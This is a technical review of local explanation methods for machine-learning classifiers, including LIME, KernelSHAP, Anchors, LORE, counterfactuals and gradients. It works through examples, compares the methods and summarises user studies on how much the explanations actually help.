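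Some applied work still treats stability as evidence of fit. In *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation*, Nanduri, Hussain and Bui (2026) repeat each LIME explanation ten times and interpret a stability near 1 as a sign that the surrogate has found a good linear approximation. The California Housing result contradicts this interpretation. They also report a fidelity of 1.00 and a stability of 0.998 for a network that detects power faults, but those scores are for SHAP explanations, which use Shapley values, not LIME.

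### What to do when a check fails

If the fit is good but the weights vary between seeds, using more queries reduces the variation. Halving it takes about four times as many queries, though GLIME's sampling can achieve the same precision with fewer. If two features keep changing places in the ranking, reporting them as tied saves queries and is more honest.

If repeated runs already give similar weights but the surrogate fits poorly, more queries will not help. The analyst can switch from probabilities to log-odds, narrow the neighbourhood to reach a target R², as Visani and colleagues do with OptiLIME, or add interactions or other nonlinear terms to the surrogate. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest using the estimated fit to choose between types of surrogate.

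If the surrogate fits the sample it was fitted to but not a fresh one, it has too many features for its effective sample size. If it fits fresh samples but not real neighbours, the sampling rule needs to change, for example to preserve the correlations in the data. If the method fails on a simple model whose important features are known, the likely cause is the settings or the software, and the analyst should fix those before explaining other models.

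Repeated retries also make the fit check less reliable. If an analyst tries 20 kernel widths and keeps the one with the best R², that R² is partly due to chance, so the final explanation needs to be tested on samples that weren't used to choose the width. If no surrogate passes, the analyst can leave out the weights and instead report the classifier's own scores for specific changes, such as reducing the applicant's debt by a stated amount. These scores don't depend on a linear fit.

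## How Shapley values, rules and gradients answer differently

A linear surrogate can fit well and give consistent explanations across runs without answering the user's question. Several other methods can explain the same prediction differently without any of them being wrong. The text "not good" is short enough to work out each explanation exactly. The classifier gives it a positive score of 0.1, compared with 0.9 for "good" alone, 0.3 for "not" alone and 0.5 for the empty text.

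### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Each player gets the amount they add when they join, averaged over every possible joining order. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) treats the features as players and the change in the score as the winnings.

We can add the two words to the text in two orders. If "good" comes first, it raises the score from 0.5 to 0.9, and "not" then lowers it to 0.1. If "not" comes first, it lowers the score from 0.5 to 0.3, and "good" then lowers it to 0.1. So "good" contributes 0.4 or -0.2, an average of 0.1, and "not" contributes -0.8 or -0.2, an average of -0.5. The two averages add up to -0.4, which is the change in score from the empty text to the full one.

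With M features, the Shapley value of feature i is

sum over the sets S without i of [s!(M-s-1)!/M!] × (score with S and i present - score with only S present),

where s is the number of features in S. A text of 30 words has about half a billion such sets for each word, so KernelSHAP estimates the values by regression. Like LIME, it switches units on and off and fits a linear model to the scores. But it gives a sample with s of the M units present the weight

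(M-1) / [C(M,s) × s × (M-s)],

where C(M,s) is the number of ways to choose s units from M. This weight is infinite when s is 0 or M, so the linear model must match the classifier exactly on the instance and on the baseline, the input with every unit absent. The intercept is therefore the baseline's score, and the contributions must sum to the change from the baseline to the instance.

For "not good", the intercept is 0.5 and the contributions must sum to -0.4. Fitting the two single-word texts exactly would require contributions of 0.4 and -0.2, which sum to 0.2, or 0.6 too much. Because the two texts have equal weight, least squares subtracts 0.3 from each contribution, leaving 0.1 and -0.5.

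The unweighted linear fit gave the same two weights as Shapley values only because the text has two words. Both methods then count a word's two contexts equally, one with the other word present and one with it absent. With three words, each word has four contexts, and the unweighted fit gives each a quarter of the weight. Shapley values give a third to the context with no other word, a third to the one with both, and a sixth to each of the remaining two. This difference can change the sign of a word's weight. Suppose a word lowers the score by 0.15 when it is alone or beside both other words, but raises it by 0.2 when it is beside just one of them. The unweighted fit gives it a weight of 0.025, while its Shapley value is -0.033.

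The two methods differ most when many units must act together. In the sepia example, where "retro" required all 60 patches to keep their tint, the unweighted fit gave each patch a coefficient of 1/2^59. The Shapley value of each patch is 1/60, so a reader can at least see that the patches share the credit.

KernelSHAP also weights samples differently from LIME, whose default text kernel favors texts that resemble the original. In a ten-word text, that kernel gives a weight of 0.98 to a sample that lacks one word and 0.02 to a sample that keeps only one. KernelSHAP gives both a weight of 0.1, so Shapley values describe how the score builds up from an empty text to the full one.

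Lundberg and Lee prove that, for a given treatment of absent features, Shapley values are the only additive contributions with three properties. The contributions account for the instance's full score, a feature that the instance lacks gets zero, and a feature's contribution never falls if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much in every context. Lundberg and Lee object that LIME chooses its kernel and penalty heuristically and so violates the first property, the third or both. With LIME's default settings, the surrogate predicts 0.49 for "not good", an error that KernelSHAP's constraint prevents. But the constraint covers only two inputs. KernelSHAP's linear model predicts 0.6 for "good" alone and 0 for "not" alone, both 0.3 too low.

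#### The meaning of an absent feature

Lundberg and Lee define the score with some features absent as the average score given the features that are present. In the parabola example, the average log-odds are -4, and the Shapley values at (1, 2) are 0 for x1, because x1² equals its average of 1 there, and 8 for x2. If an absent feature takes its mean value instead, the Shapley values are -4 and 8. The gradient is (-8, 4). Depending on the method, an analyst could report that x1 is irrelevant, half as important as x2, or twice as important.

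When features are correlated, one must also choose whether to average over the values that an absent feature plausibly takes given the others, or over all its values in the data. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the two agree in general only when the features are independent. Suppose the score equals x1, and an unused feature x2 has a correlation of 0.9 with x1. If both are standard normal and the instance is (1, 1), averaging over plausible values gives x1 a Shapley value of 0.55 and x2 a value of 0.45, while averaging over all values gives 1 and 0.

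An auditor who wants to know whether a classifier uses race would need the second version, which assigns zero to features the classifier doesn't use. But this version requires scoring inputs that mix the instance's values with other people's, and *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025) criticises such inputs for not following the data's distribution. KernelSHAP, like LIME, can therefore query the classifier on impossible inputs.

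### Anchors, rules that preserve the label

A list of weights does not state which other inputs it applies to. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, replace the weights with an if-then rule. The rule's precision is the share of altered inputs satisfying it that keep the instance's label. Its coverage is the share of all altered inputs to which it applies. An anchor is a rule with a precision of at least τ, which they set to 0.95. The search works as follows:

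1. Start with an empty rule, which applies to every input.
2. Make candidate rules by adding one condition that is true of the instance.
3. Sample inputs that satisfy each candidate, query the classifier and estimate the precision. A bandit algorithm, which decides where the next query is most useful, concentrates on the candidates that are hardest to tell apart.
4. Keep the ten best candidates and extend them in the same way.
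5. Of the rules that almost certainly reach τ, return the one with the greatest coverage.

With a decision threshold of 0.5, the classifier labels "not good" negative. If we alter the text by deleting words, the two texts that contain "not" score 0.1 and 0.3, so both are negative. The word "not" alone is therefore an anchor with a precision of 1, and it covers two of the four texts. A rule that requires only "good" has a precision of one half. The explanation leaves out "good" because, when "not" is present, the label is negative with or without it.

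An anchor rule depends on how the software alters the text. Ribeiro and colleagues replace words with others of the same part of speech instead of deleting them, so "not good" could become "not bad". For their sentiment network, the anchor was "not bad" in a positive sentence and "not good" in a negative one. LIME gave "not" a positive weight in the first sentence, and a reader who applied that weight to the second would have been wrong.

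In a test of this kind of misreading, 26 students with some training in machine learning saw explanations of a model's predictions and then guessed its output on new inputs, or answered "I don't know". After one explanation on census data, 100% of the guesses were right with anchors and 68% with LIME. On data about released prisoners, 98% were right with either method. After two explanations, LIME was slightly ahead on the census data (90% against 87%) and well behind on the prisoner data (73% against 96%). Anchors also did clearly better on both images in a test with questions about pictures.

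Part of this accuracy came from guessing less often. On the census data, students with one anchor guessed in 43% of cases, compared with 89% for students with LIME. The lower rate is useful because it shows that they knew when the rule did not apply, but it also means that the rule covered fewer cases.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues that a single pointwise explanation gives no information about a complex decision function unless one assumes that the function is simple or the explanation is locally stable. A rule with a stated coverage and precision provides some of the missing information, at least for inputs sampled the same way as in the search for the rule.

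Anchors work poorly near the decision boundary, where almost any change flips the label. In one example, a model gave a person a 0.57 probability of earning more than $50,000. The anchor for that prediction needed nine of the twelve attributes, so it applied to hardly anyone else. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that a linear explanation may be preferable in such cases.

### LORE and counterfactual explanations

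*Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2018) gives rules for keeping a decision and separate rules for changing it. Its method, LORE, works on tables and generates neighbours with a genetic algorithm that runs for ten generations. The algorithm starts with copies of the instance. In each generation, it swaps feature values between pairs, redraws some values at random, and keeps the neighbours with the highest scores. A neighbour gets one point for having the required label and up to one more for being close to the instance, but loses a point if it is identical to the instance. LORE runs the search once for each label, so the sample contains both classes in equal numbers.

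LORE then fits a decision tree to the neighbours. The rule is the path the instance follows through the tree. The counterfactual rules are the paths to the other label with the fewest conditions that the instance fails.

In an example from the paper, the system refuses a loan to a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800. The applicant's path through the tree gives the rule "age at most 25, clerk, income at most 900: deny". Four other paths lead to "grant". LORE reports the two on which the applicant fails only one condition. One requires an income above 900, and the other requires a different job. The applicant fails two conditions on each of the remaining paths.

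Counting failed conditions doesn't account for how hard each one is to meet, so raising an income by 101 counts the same as changing jobs. For one defendant, a counterfactual rule required a different race. That is valuable evidence of discrimination, but the defendant can't act on it.

Guidotti and colleagues report that the tree matched the classifier's labels with an F1 score of 0.988 on neighbours in German credit data, but these were the neighbours used to grow the tree. For the applicants themselves, the tree gave the classifier's label in 92.5% of cases, so for about one applicant in 13 the rule explained a decision that the classifier had not made.

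Vlassopoulos and colleagues object that LORE draws its same-class samples around the instance and not near the boundary. That is true, but those samples are only half the total. The other half must have the opposite label and be as close as possible to the instance, so they should cluster just across the nearest boundary.

A counterfactual explanation can also be the closest input that gets a different decision, instead of a rule. Deleting "not" from "not good" raises the score to 0.9 and flips the label, while deleting "good" raises it only to 0.3. The explanation is that the text would have been positive without "not". This needs no linear model and makes no claim about other texts, so the interaction between the words is not a problem.

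The drawback is that one example conveys little. Vlassopoulos and colleagues point out that the user has to work out which differences matter, and this is difficult when two images are nearly identical. A linear fit at the boundary starts from almost the same point but adds the directions in which the label changes. Both methods depend on the distance measure, and both can end up in a small region of inputs that never occur.

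### The plain gradient

A plain gradient requires no sampling. The analyst can compute it from the model's internals or approximate it by making tiny changes to numerical features, which requires unrounded scores. The gradient describes the model only in an infinitesimal neighbourhood around the input.

The formula for "not good" from the earlier section was 0.5 + 0.4 good - 0.2 not - 0.6 (good × not). Its slopes at the full text are -0.2 for "good" and -0.8 for "not", the same as LIME's weights with a vanishingly narrow kernel. These slopes describe the effect of a tiny change, such as removing one per cent of a word. If the classifier used the square of "not" in this formula, all four scores would stay the same, because 0 and 1 are their own squares, but the slope for "not" would double to -1.6. Shapley values, anchors and counterfactuals would not change, because they use only the scores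 of texts in which each word is either kept or removed entirely.

Small changes to numerical features are meaningful, so the gradient is the most direct measure of sensitivity to them. However, it fails where the score is flat. SmoothGrad uses a wider neighbourhood but still requires gradients.

### Local approximations with different neighbourhoods

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows that eight methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP and several based on gradients, all find the linear model g that minimises the average loss between g and the classifier over altered inputs near the instance. The methods differ in how they alter the input and in their loss, which measures how well g matches either the classifier's scores or its slopes.

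The table applies six of these methods to "not good", using the formula above when a method needs fractions of a word. Occlusion removes one unit at a time, and integrated gradients averages the slopes along a straight line from the baseline to the instance.

| Method | Altered inputs | What g has to match | "good" | "not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, straight-line distance | Words deleted; fuller texts count more | Scores | 0.1 to -0.2 | -0.5 to -0.8 |
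| KernelSHAP | Words deleted; Shapley weights | Scores | 0.1 | -0.5 |
| Occlusion | One word deleted at a time | Scores | -0.2 | -0.8 |
| Plain gradient | Vanishingly small noise | Slopes | -0.2 | -0.8 |
| SmoothGrad | Normal noise around the full text | Slopes | -0.2 | -0.8 |
| Integrated gradients | Both words scaled together from 0 to 1 | Slopes | 0.1 | -0.5 |

The methods give "good" different signs because they use different neighbourhoods. "Good" lowers the score in methods that stay close to the full text, but raises it on average in methods that range from the empty text to the full one. LIME can give either sign, depending on the kernel width.

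Han and colleagues also prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. However accurate an explanation is in one neighbourhood, its largest error in some other neighbourhood is at least as great as the smallest worst-case error that any linear model could achieve. With the two-word text, for example, the absolute errors on the four texts add up to at least 0.6 whatever the weights and intercept. Three methods reach this minimum but distribute the error differently. The unweighted fit has an error of 0.15 on each text. KernelSHAP has no error on the full and empty texts and 0.3 on each of the others. LIME's narrowest kernel puts the entire 0.6 on the empty text.

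*Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) goes too far in taking this theorem to imply that the choice of method inevitably introduces bias, because the neighbourhood with the large error may not interest the user. Han and colleagues themselves conclude that specifying a neighbourhood and a loss determines the best explanation.

Their experiments show that a test can favour methods that use the same neighbourhood as the test. They explained a neural network that predicts life expectancy from 20 features of a country, then altered the features that each method had ranked lowest. If the ranking is good, this should barely change the prediction. LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion and integrated gradients did best when the features were replaced with zero, while SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best when normally distributed noise was added instead.

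Han and colleagues suggest choosing between methods by checking whether each would recover a linear model exactly. On numerical data, the gradient and SmoothGrad return the model's coefficients, while LIME and KernelSHAP, in the paper's formulation, return each coefficient multiplied by the feature's value. They therefore recommend the gradient and SmoothGrad for such data. This is good advice for someone who wants slopes, but the product is the correct answer for someone who wants to know how much a feature has moved the score from a baseline of zero. If the coefficient is 2 and the feature's value is 3, the feature has moved the score by 6.

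The framework also covers only part of LIME. It describes a version that switches features to zero, so its result about coefficients does not apply to the value ranges that the LIME library uses by default for tabular data.

### How often the methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly use such methods. Twenty-two almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. Nearly all thought the numerical values could not be compared between methods.

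Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common, and sign agreement also requires the signs to match. For "not good", KernelSHAP gives 0.1 to "good" and -0.5 to "not", while the gradient gives them -0.2 and -0.8. With k = 2, feature agreement is 1 even though the two explanations give "good" opposite signs, which lowers sign agreement to 0.5.

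"The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning" applies LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods to tables, news texts and photographs. It uses enough samples for the weights to stabilize, so sampling error explains little of its results.

- **Criminal defendants, seven features:** for a neural network, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for several defendants.
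- **News texts:** for the top 11 words, fewer than 10% held the same rank in most pairs of explanations.
- **Photographs:** LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely on patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which rank single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

Feature agreement looked better on the defendants' data, but that comparison used the top five features (k = 5) out of only seven. Any two lists of five must share at least three features, and random lists would score 0.71 on average.

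On that data, the plain gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed with the gradient multiplied by the input. The two pairs agreed poorly with each other. This supports Han and colleagues' account, because the first pair measures slopes and the second multiplies slopes by feature values.

In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. Participants chose KernelSHAP 67% of the time it appeared and the gradient multiplied by the input 7% of the time. A third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or publication date. Another third cited a match with the participant's own intuition, which is worrying because an explanation that only confirms expectations cannot reveal a fault in the model. Of the 14 participants who met disagreements at work, seven relied on personal rules of thumb,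 five had no clear way to resolve them, and two used a measure such as fidelity. The often-quoted figure of 86% without a principled method refers to the first two groups, 12 of these 14 people.

Later work mostly tries to explain why methods disagree. Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which explanation is correct is usually ill-posed, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting choices such as the baseline and the perturbation distribution. *GRANITE* (2026) attributes disagreement to how methods mask features and handle interactions, and looks for regions of the input space where explanations agree. Two methods can also react differently to the same change. When Patel rounded ages, KernelSHAP's weight for age moved beyond sampling noise in all six conditions, but LIME's did so in only two.

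*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead trains the model so that explanation methods agree more. This doesn't help someone who can only query a finished classifier, and the agreement would not show that either explanation suits the user's question. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) keeps the explanation method fixed and compares models that make the same predictions. Their SHAP explanations can still differ, so retraining can change an explanation without changing the model's decisions.

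When two methods disagree, an analyst should first check whether they explained the same output and used the same baseline and neighbourhood. If not, both answers may be right. If these match and the loss does too, the likely causes are sampling error, regularisation or a software fault. The table shows which questions each method suits and gives its result for "not good".

| Method | Question | Samples drawn | Output for "not good" | Typical failure |
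|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local linear fit (LIME) | How does the score change, on average, around this input? | Random alterations, weighted by closeness | "good" between 0.1 and -0.2, "not" between -0.5 and -0.8 | The answer depends on the kernel width and hides interactions |
| KernelSHAP | How do the features share the change from a baseline? | Random subsets of features | 0.1 and -0.5 | The answer depends on the baseline and may use impossible inputs |
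| Anchors | What is enough to keep this label? | Alterations that satisfy a candidate rule | "not" is enough | Long rules with little coverage near the boundary |
| LORE | Which rule gives this label, and which gives the other? | Close neighbours from both classes | Negative with "not", positive without it | The tree may give the instance the wrong label |
| Counterfactual | What is the smallest change that flips the label? | A search for close inputs with another label | Delete "not" | The change may be impossible, or one of several |
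| Plain gradient | How does the score respond to a tiny change? | None | -0.2 and -0.8, if fractions of a word make sense | Zero where the score is flat, and no information about larger changes |

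## What a reader may conclude from the weights

A doctor or a loan officer reading the weights wants to know whether the classifier uses a feature, whether a change to the input would alter the decision, or whether they can rely on the classifier next month. Even when the method suits the question and the surrogate fits well and gives similar weights across repeated runs, the weights support some of these conclusions much better than others.

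| Conclusion | What it needs besides a good fit |
|---|---|
| The score responds to this feature nearby | Enough samples, features altered independently, and a surrogate that includes every feature |
| A feature with no weight is unused | Queries that change the feature, alone and together with others |
| Changing the feature will change the decision | A query at the changed input, and a change the person can make |
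| The feature causes the outcome in the world | An experiment or causal knowledge about the world |
| The model behaves this way elsewhere | Explanations or queries for other instances |

### From the weights to the classifier and the world

The safest conclusion from a clearly non-zero weight is that the classifier uses the feature somewhere in the sampled region, because in tabular data an unused feature gets a weight of zero apart from sampling noise. The classifier may use the feature only far from the instance, as in the example of a score confined to one distant rectangle. Changing only that feature in the instance and querying the classifier a few times would reveal this.

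The lack of a weight is much weaker evidence that the classifier ignores a feature than a weight is that it uses one, because a feature's effects can cancel out across the neighbourhood or depend on another feature. LIME may also have left the feature out to keep the list short, or the interpretable representation may have no unit for it, as with the sepia tint.

To predict whether changing an input will change the decision, the linear model has to hold over the entire change. In the parabola example, the weight of x1 at (1, 2) is -8, which suggests that lowering x1 makes the positive decision safer. Lowering it to 0 does, but at x1 = -1.5 the linear model predicts log-odds of 24, while the classifier's log-odds are -1 and the label has flipped. A fit at the nearest boundary gives a better direction for small changes, but the person may not be able to make them. The analyst can instead query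 the classifier on the changed input.

The weights describe only the classifier, not the world outside it. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) studies spurious signals, which are input features that help predict the label but have no meaningful connection to the process that produces it. One of its examples is a hospital tag in an X-ray of a child's hand. If a model estimates bone age from the tag, a correct explanation gives the tag a large weight. Removing the tag would change the model's estimate but have no effect on the child's actual bone age.

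A real cause can also have no weight if the model gets the same information from a correlated feature. Equally accurate models may rely on different features in a correlated pair. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) starts from this possibility and proves that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. An explanation of one such model is therefore poor evidence about which feature matters in the world.

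An explanation of one input also may not hold for others, so describing a whole model takes several explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that a locally faithful explanation need not be globally faithful. In the parabola example, the slope on x1 is -8 at (1, 2) and 8 at (-1, 2), so an explanation of either instance gives the wrong sign for the other.

### Submodular pick

Reading explanations takes time, so Ribeiro and colleagues let the user set a budget B, the number of explanations they are willing to read. Their method for choosing them, submodular pick, works as follows:

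1. Explain every instance in a set and record the absolute weight of each feature in each explanation.
2. Give each feature an importance equal to the square root of the sum of its absolute weights over all instances.
3. Define the coverage of a group of explanations as the total importance of the features that appear in at least one of them.
4. Start with an empty group and keep adding the explanation that raises coverage the most, until the group has B members.

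Suppose two messages each have weights of 0.32 for "host" and 0.18 for "posting", and a third has a weight of 0.16 for "church". The importances of the three words are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. The first pick is one of the two similar messages, with a coverage of 1.4. The other would add no coverage, so the second pick is the message with "church", despite its smaller weight. Finding the best possible group is NP-hard, but picking the message that adds the most coverage at each step always reaches at least 63% (1 - 1/e) of the best coverage. This holds because an explanation never adds more coverage to a large group than to a smaller group inside it, a property called submodularity.

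The user gets a varied sample of explanations, not a model of the whole classifier. The method ignores the signs of the weights and counts a feature as covered once it appears in one explanation. It may therefore show a message in which "good" has a positive weight and skip one in which "not" makes that weight negative. Ribeiro and colleagues left images for future work because patches in different images do not correspond to each other.

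### The 2016 user studies

Ribeiro and colleagues ran three studies with people, two of which used the newsgroup messages about Christianity and atheism. A support vector machine classifier reached 94.0% accuracy on the test messages, partly by using words with no connection to religion. For example, "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. To test the classifier on other text, the researchers collected 819 web pages for each class, and its accuracy there was only 57.3%. They then trained a second version after removing many of the misleading words. It scored lower on the test messages (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%).

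In the first study, 100 crowd workers with no expertise in machine learning took part in each version. They saw the two classifiers' explanations side by side for six messages, with six words in each explanation, and chose the classifier they thought would do better in the real world. Participants were good at picking the better classifier with every explanation method tested. They did best with LIME explanations of messages selected by submodular pick. The worse classifier had the higher test accuracy.

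In the second study, workers saw ten messages, each explained by ten words, and tried to improve the worse classifier by marking words for deletion. Ten people did the first round, and the researchers retrained the classifier separately for each. Five new people then worked on each of the ten resulting classifiers, and a third round with five people per classifier brought the total to 250. The three rounds took just under 11 minutes of work per classifier and raised accuracy on the web pages. Workers removed an average of 200 words with messages chosen by submodular pick and 157 with messages chosen at random.

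The best-known study used photographs of wolves and huskies. The researchers chose 20 training images so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The resulting classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the image. The researchers showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight predictions were right, and the two errors were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students then saw the same images with LIME's explanations.

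| Students, of 27 | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 | 3 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible feature | 12 | 25 |

The change is large, but some of it may come from seeing the photographs a second time, because no comparison group looked at them twice without explanations. Twelve students had already thought of snow before seeing the explanations. Every student saw a flawed classifier, so the study can't show whether the explanations would have made them distrust a sound one.

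### Predicting what the model will do

People who understand a model should be able to predict its output. A model is called simulatable if people can do this. In forward simulation, a person predicts the output for a new input. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input, its output and an explanation, then predicts the output for an altered version of the input. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) applies the counterfactual test to explanations of language models.

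Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, gave both tests to 32 undergraduates who had studied computer science or statistics. In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples and predicted the model's output for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and made the predictions again. The explained examples had to be separate from the test inputs because LIME's explanation includes a predicted probability, which would reveal the model's output. The model was wrong on half of the inputs, so participants could not succeed by guessing the true label.

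On census data, LIME raised participants' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points (±8.8) from a baseline of 70.7%. On film reviews, it raised accuracy by only 1.0 point (±9.6) from a baseline of 62.7%. The census result was the only significant one among ten combinations of method and data. If none of the methods had any effect, at least one of ten such results would be this strong about 13% of the time. Participants rated the explanations, but Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings went with better predictions.

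One failure shows how a reader can misapply a correct weight. The model gave a positive label to "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events". The altered version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid", and the label changed to negative. After participants saw explanations from the various methods, only 7 of their 13 responses were right. LIME had listed all three original words, but with weights below 0.04 in absolute value, compared with an intercept of 0.91. LIME estimates the effect of deleting words, so a small weight for "human" is not evidence about the effect of replacing it with "devoid".

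*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) replaces the participants with an algorithm that learns to predict the model's output. After 16 training examples, its accuracy was 94.2% with LIME, 89.2% with Anchors and 82.3% without explanations, the same order as for the students. But the algorithm received an explanation of each input whose output it had to predict, so some of its accuracy may come from explanations that revealed the answer.

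Two studies from 2026 tested larger groups, though neither used LIME. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues simulated a classifier that labelled a curve by whether it contained a particular peak or valley. A heatmap marked the part of the curve that determined the label. For some participants, the researchers shifted the heatmap so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the right part. The 200 participants practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted the labels of 20 more. They also described the pattern they thought the classifier used.

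| Heatmap covering the right part | Correct predictions | Named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50%, so the less accurate heatmaps were almost useless. The difference between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. More worryingly, only about a quarter of the people with perfect heatmaps could name the pattern. A heatmap, like a highlighted patch in a photograph, shows which region matters but not which property of that region, so better fidelity alone would not solve this problem.

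*Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) compared linear weights with decision-tree rules in a study of 340 participants and 27,600 trials. Weights helped most on wine data, where the features had roughly linear effects, and rules helped most on mushroom data, where the effects were nonlinear. Participants were worse at changing one feature to get a different decision than at predicting the decision. Readers of a local explanation must also judge whether the weights apply to a new input, which these participants did not have to do because their explanations described the whole model.

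### What the impossibility theorems cover

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask what a user can infer about a score near an instance from the numbers that an explanation method assigns to the features. For example, does the score rise or fall as a feature increases? Their main theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear:

- **Complete:** the numbers add up to the instance's score minus the average score over a baseline.
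- **Linear:** if the score is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the number it would get if its function were the whole model.

Integrated gradients has both properties under mild conditions. So do Shapley values that average over all of an absent feature's values in the data, as KernelSHAP's usually do. The theorem does not cover LIME, SmoothGrad or the plain gradient. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for Shapley values that average only over values that are plausible given the other features, but have not proved it.

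Suppose a model's only feature is income, and its score is 0.3 at the baseline income and 0.7 at the applicant's income. Any complete method must assign 0.4 to income, whether the score is still rising at the applicant's income or peaked at a lower income and is now falling. For any two local behaviours, the proof similarly constructs models that show those behaviours near the instance but differ elsewhere so that the method assigns the same number in both.

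In the parabola example, the Shapley value and the slope can have opposite signs. At x1 = 0.5, the Shapley value is 3 and the slope is -4. Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers who studied clinical trials and concluded from Shapley values near zero that eligibility criteria had no effect on patient survival. The theorem shows that this inference is not generally valid.

The theorem requires continuous features, some baseline data outside the neighbourhood, and a class of models rich enough to include piecewise linear functions, such as ReLU networks. It then states that no rule for telling two local behaviours apart from these numbers can be guaranteed to beat random guessing. This is a worst-case result, so the numbers may still be informative about the networks that training usually produces. In a simple family of polynomials with a random coefficient, the sign disagrees with the slope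 more than a quarter of the time on average. (The proof also needs the feature's baseline average to be zero, a condition missing from the statement.)

Experiments on real networks, using five tabular and three image datasets, tested how well each method could be used to infer whether raising a feature raises the score and whether the score is sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as random guessing in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

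The LIME results are weak evidence about the released software, because the version of LIME defined in the paper has no intercept and a heavy penalty. If a model has one feature with value 1 and always returns a score of 1, this version gives the feature a weight of 0.48 even though the model ignores it. But LIME's default method for tables has a weakness similar to the one in the theorem. Each weight compares average scores inside and outside a range, so changing the scores outside the range can produce almost any weight without affecting the score near the instance.

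Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and querying the model many times to answer it. Assuming the score cannot change faster than its inputs, they estimate that about 20,000 queries would detect, with over 90% probability, whether changing ten features by up to 5% can move the score by more than 1%. For a single feature, about ten random queries would be enough.

### Confirming a suspected flaw and finding an unknown one

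In the 2016 studies, the researchers knew about the snow and the misleading words in advance. Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations also help when the user does not know what to look for. They trained models on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs after adding a signal (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the images of one class. They then added the signal to images that a model had put in other classes. They counted the model as flawed if it reclassified more than 85% of these images into the class with the signal, and as sound if it reclassified fewer than 10%.

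The experiment used four gradient-based methods, including SmoothGrad but not LIME, to explain the models, and compared the heatmaps using a similarity score that is 1 for identical images. For hand X-rays with a tag, SmoothGrad's heatmaps of the flawed model scored 0.66 for similarity to an ideal heatmap that marked only the tag. Someone who already suspected the tag could therefore have confirmed that the model relied on it. But heatmaps of the sound model, which did not rely on the tag, scored 0.53. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur.

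For X-rays without a tag, the heatmaps of the flawed and sound models had a similarity of 0.39. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that these explanations would not alert a user to the flaw. The similarity score alone is not enough to establish this, because it is low enough for the heatmaps to look different, and the main results do not include the similarity between two sound models. But a user with only one model could still miss the flaw, because they would have no other heatmaps for comparison.

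They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Some participants were warned about possible spurious signals. The flawed model's median rating was 4 without explanations and 3 with SmoothGrad, whether or not participants had been warned. Participants who saw SmoothGrad were therefore less positive but did not clearly reject the model. The median was 2 only among participants who had been warned and used concept activation, which measures how much a model depends on a concept that the user names.

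This is indirect evidence about LIME, which highlights patches instead of single pixels. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanations may reveal unknown spurious correlations. It proposes a score for comparing all types of explainer on this task.

Confirming a suspected flaw is easier than finding an unknown one because the analyst already knows which inputs to explain and what to look for. An analyst can notice an unknown flaw only if it occurs in the inputs they inspect. The word "posting" appeared in 22% of the newsgroup messages, so a random sample of ten messages would include it 92% of the time. If a tag appeared on 1% of X-rays, a random sample of ten images would include it 10% of the time.

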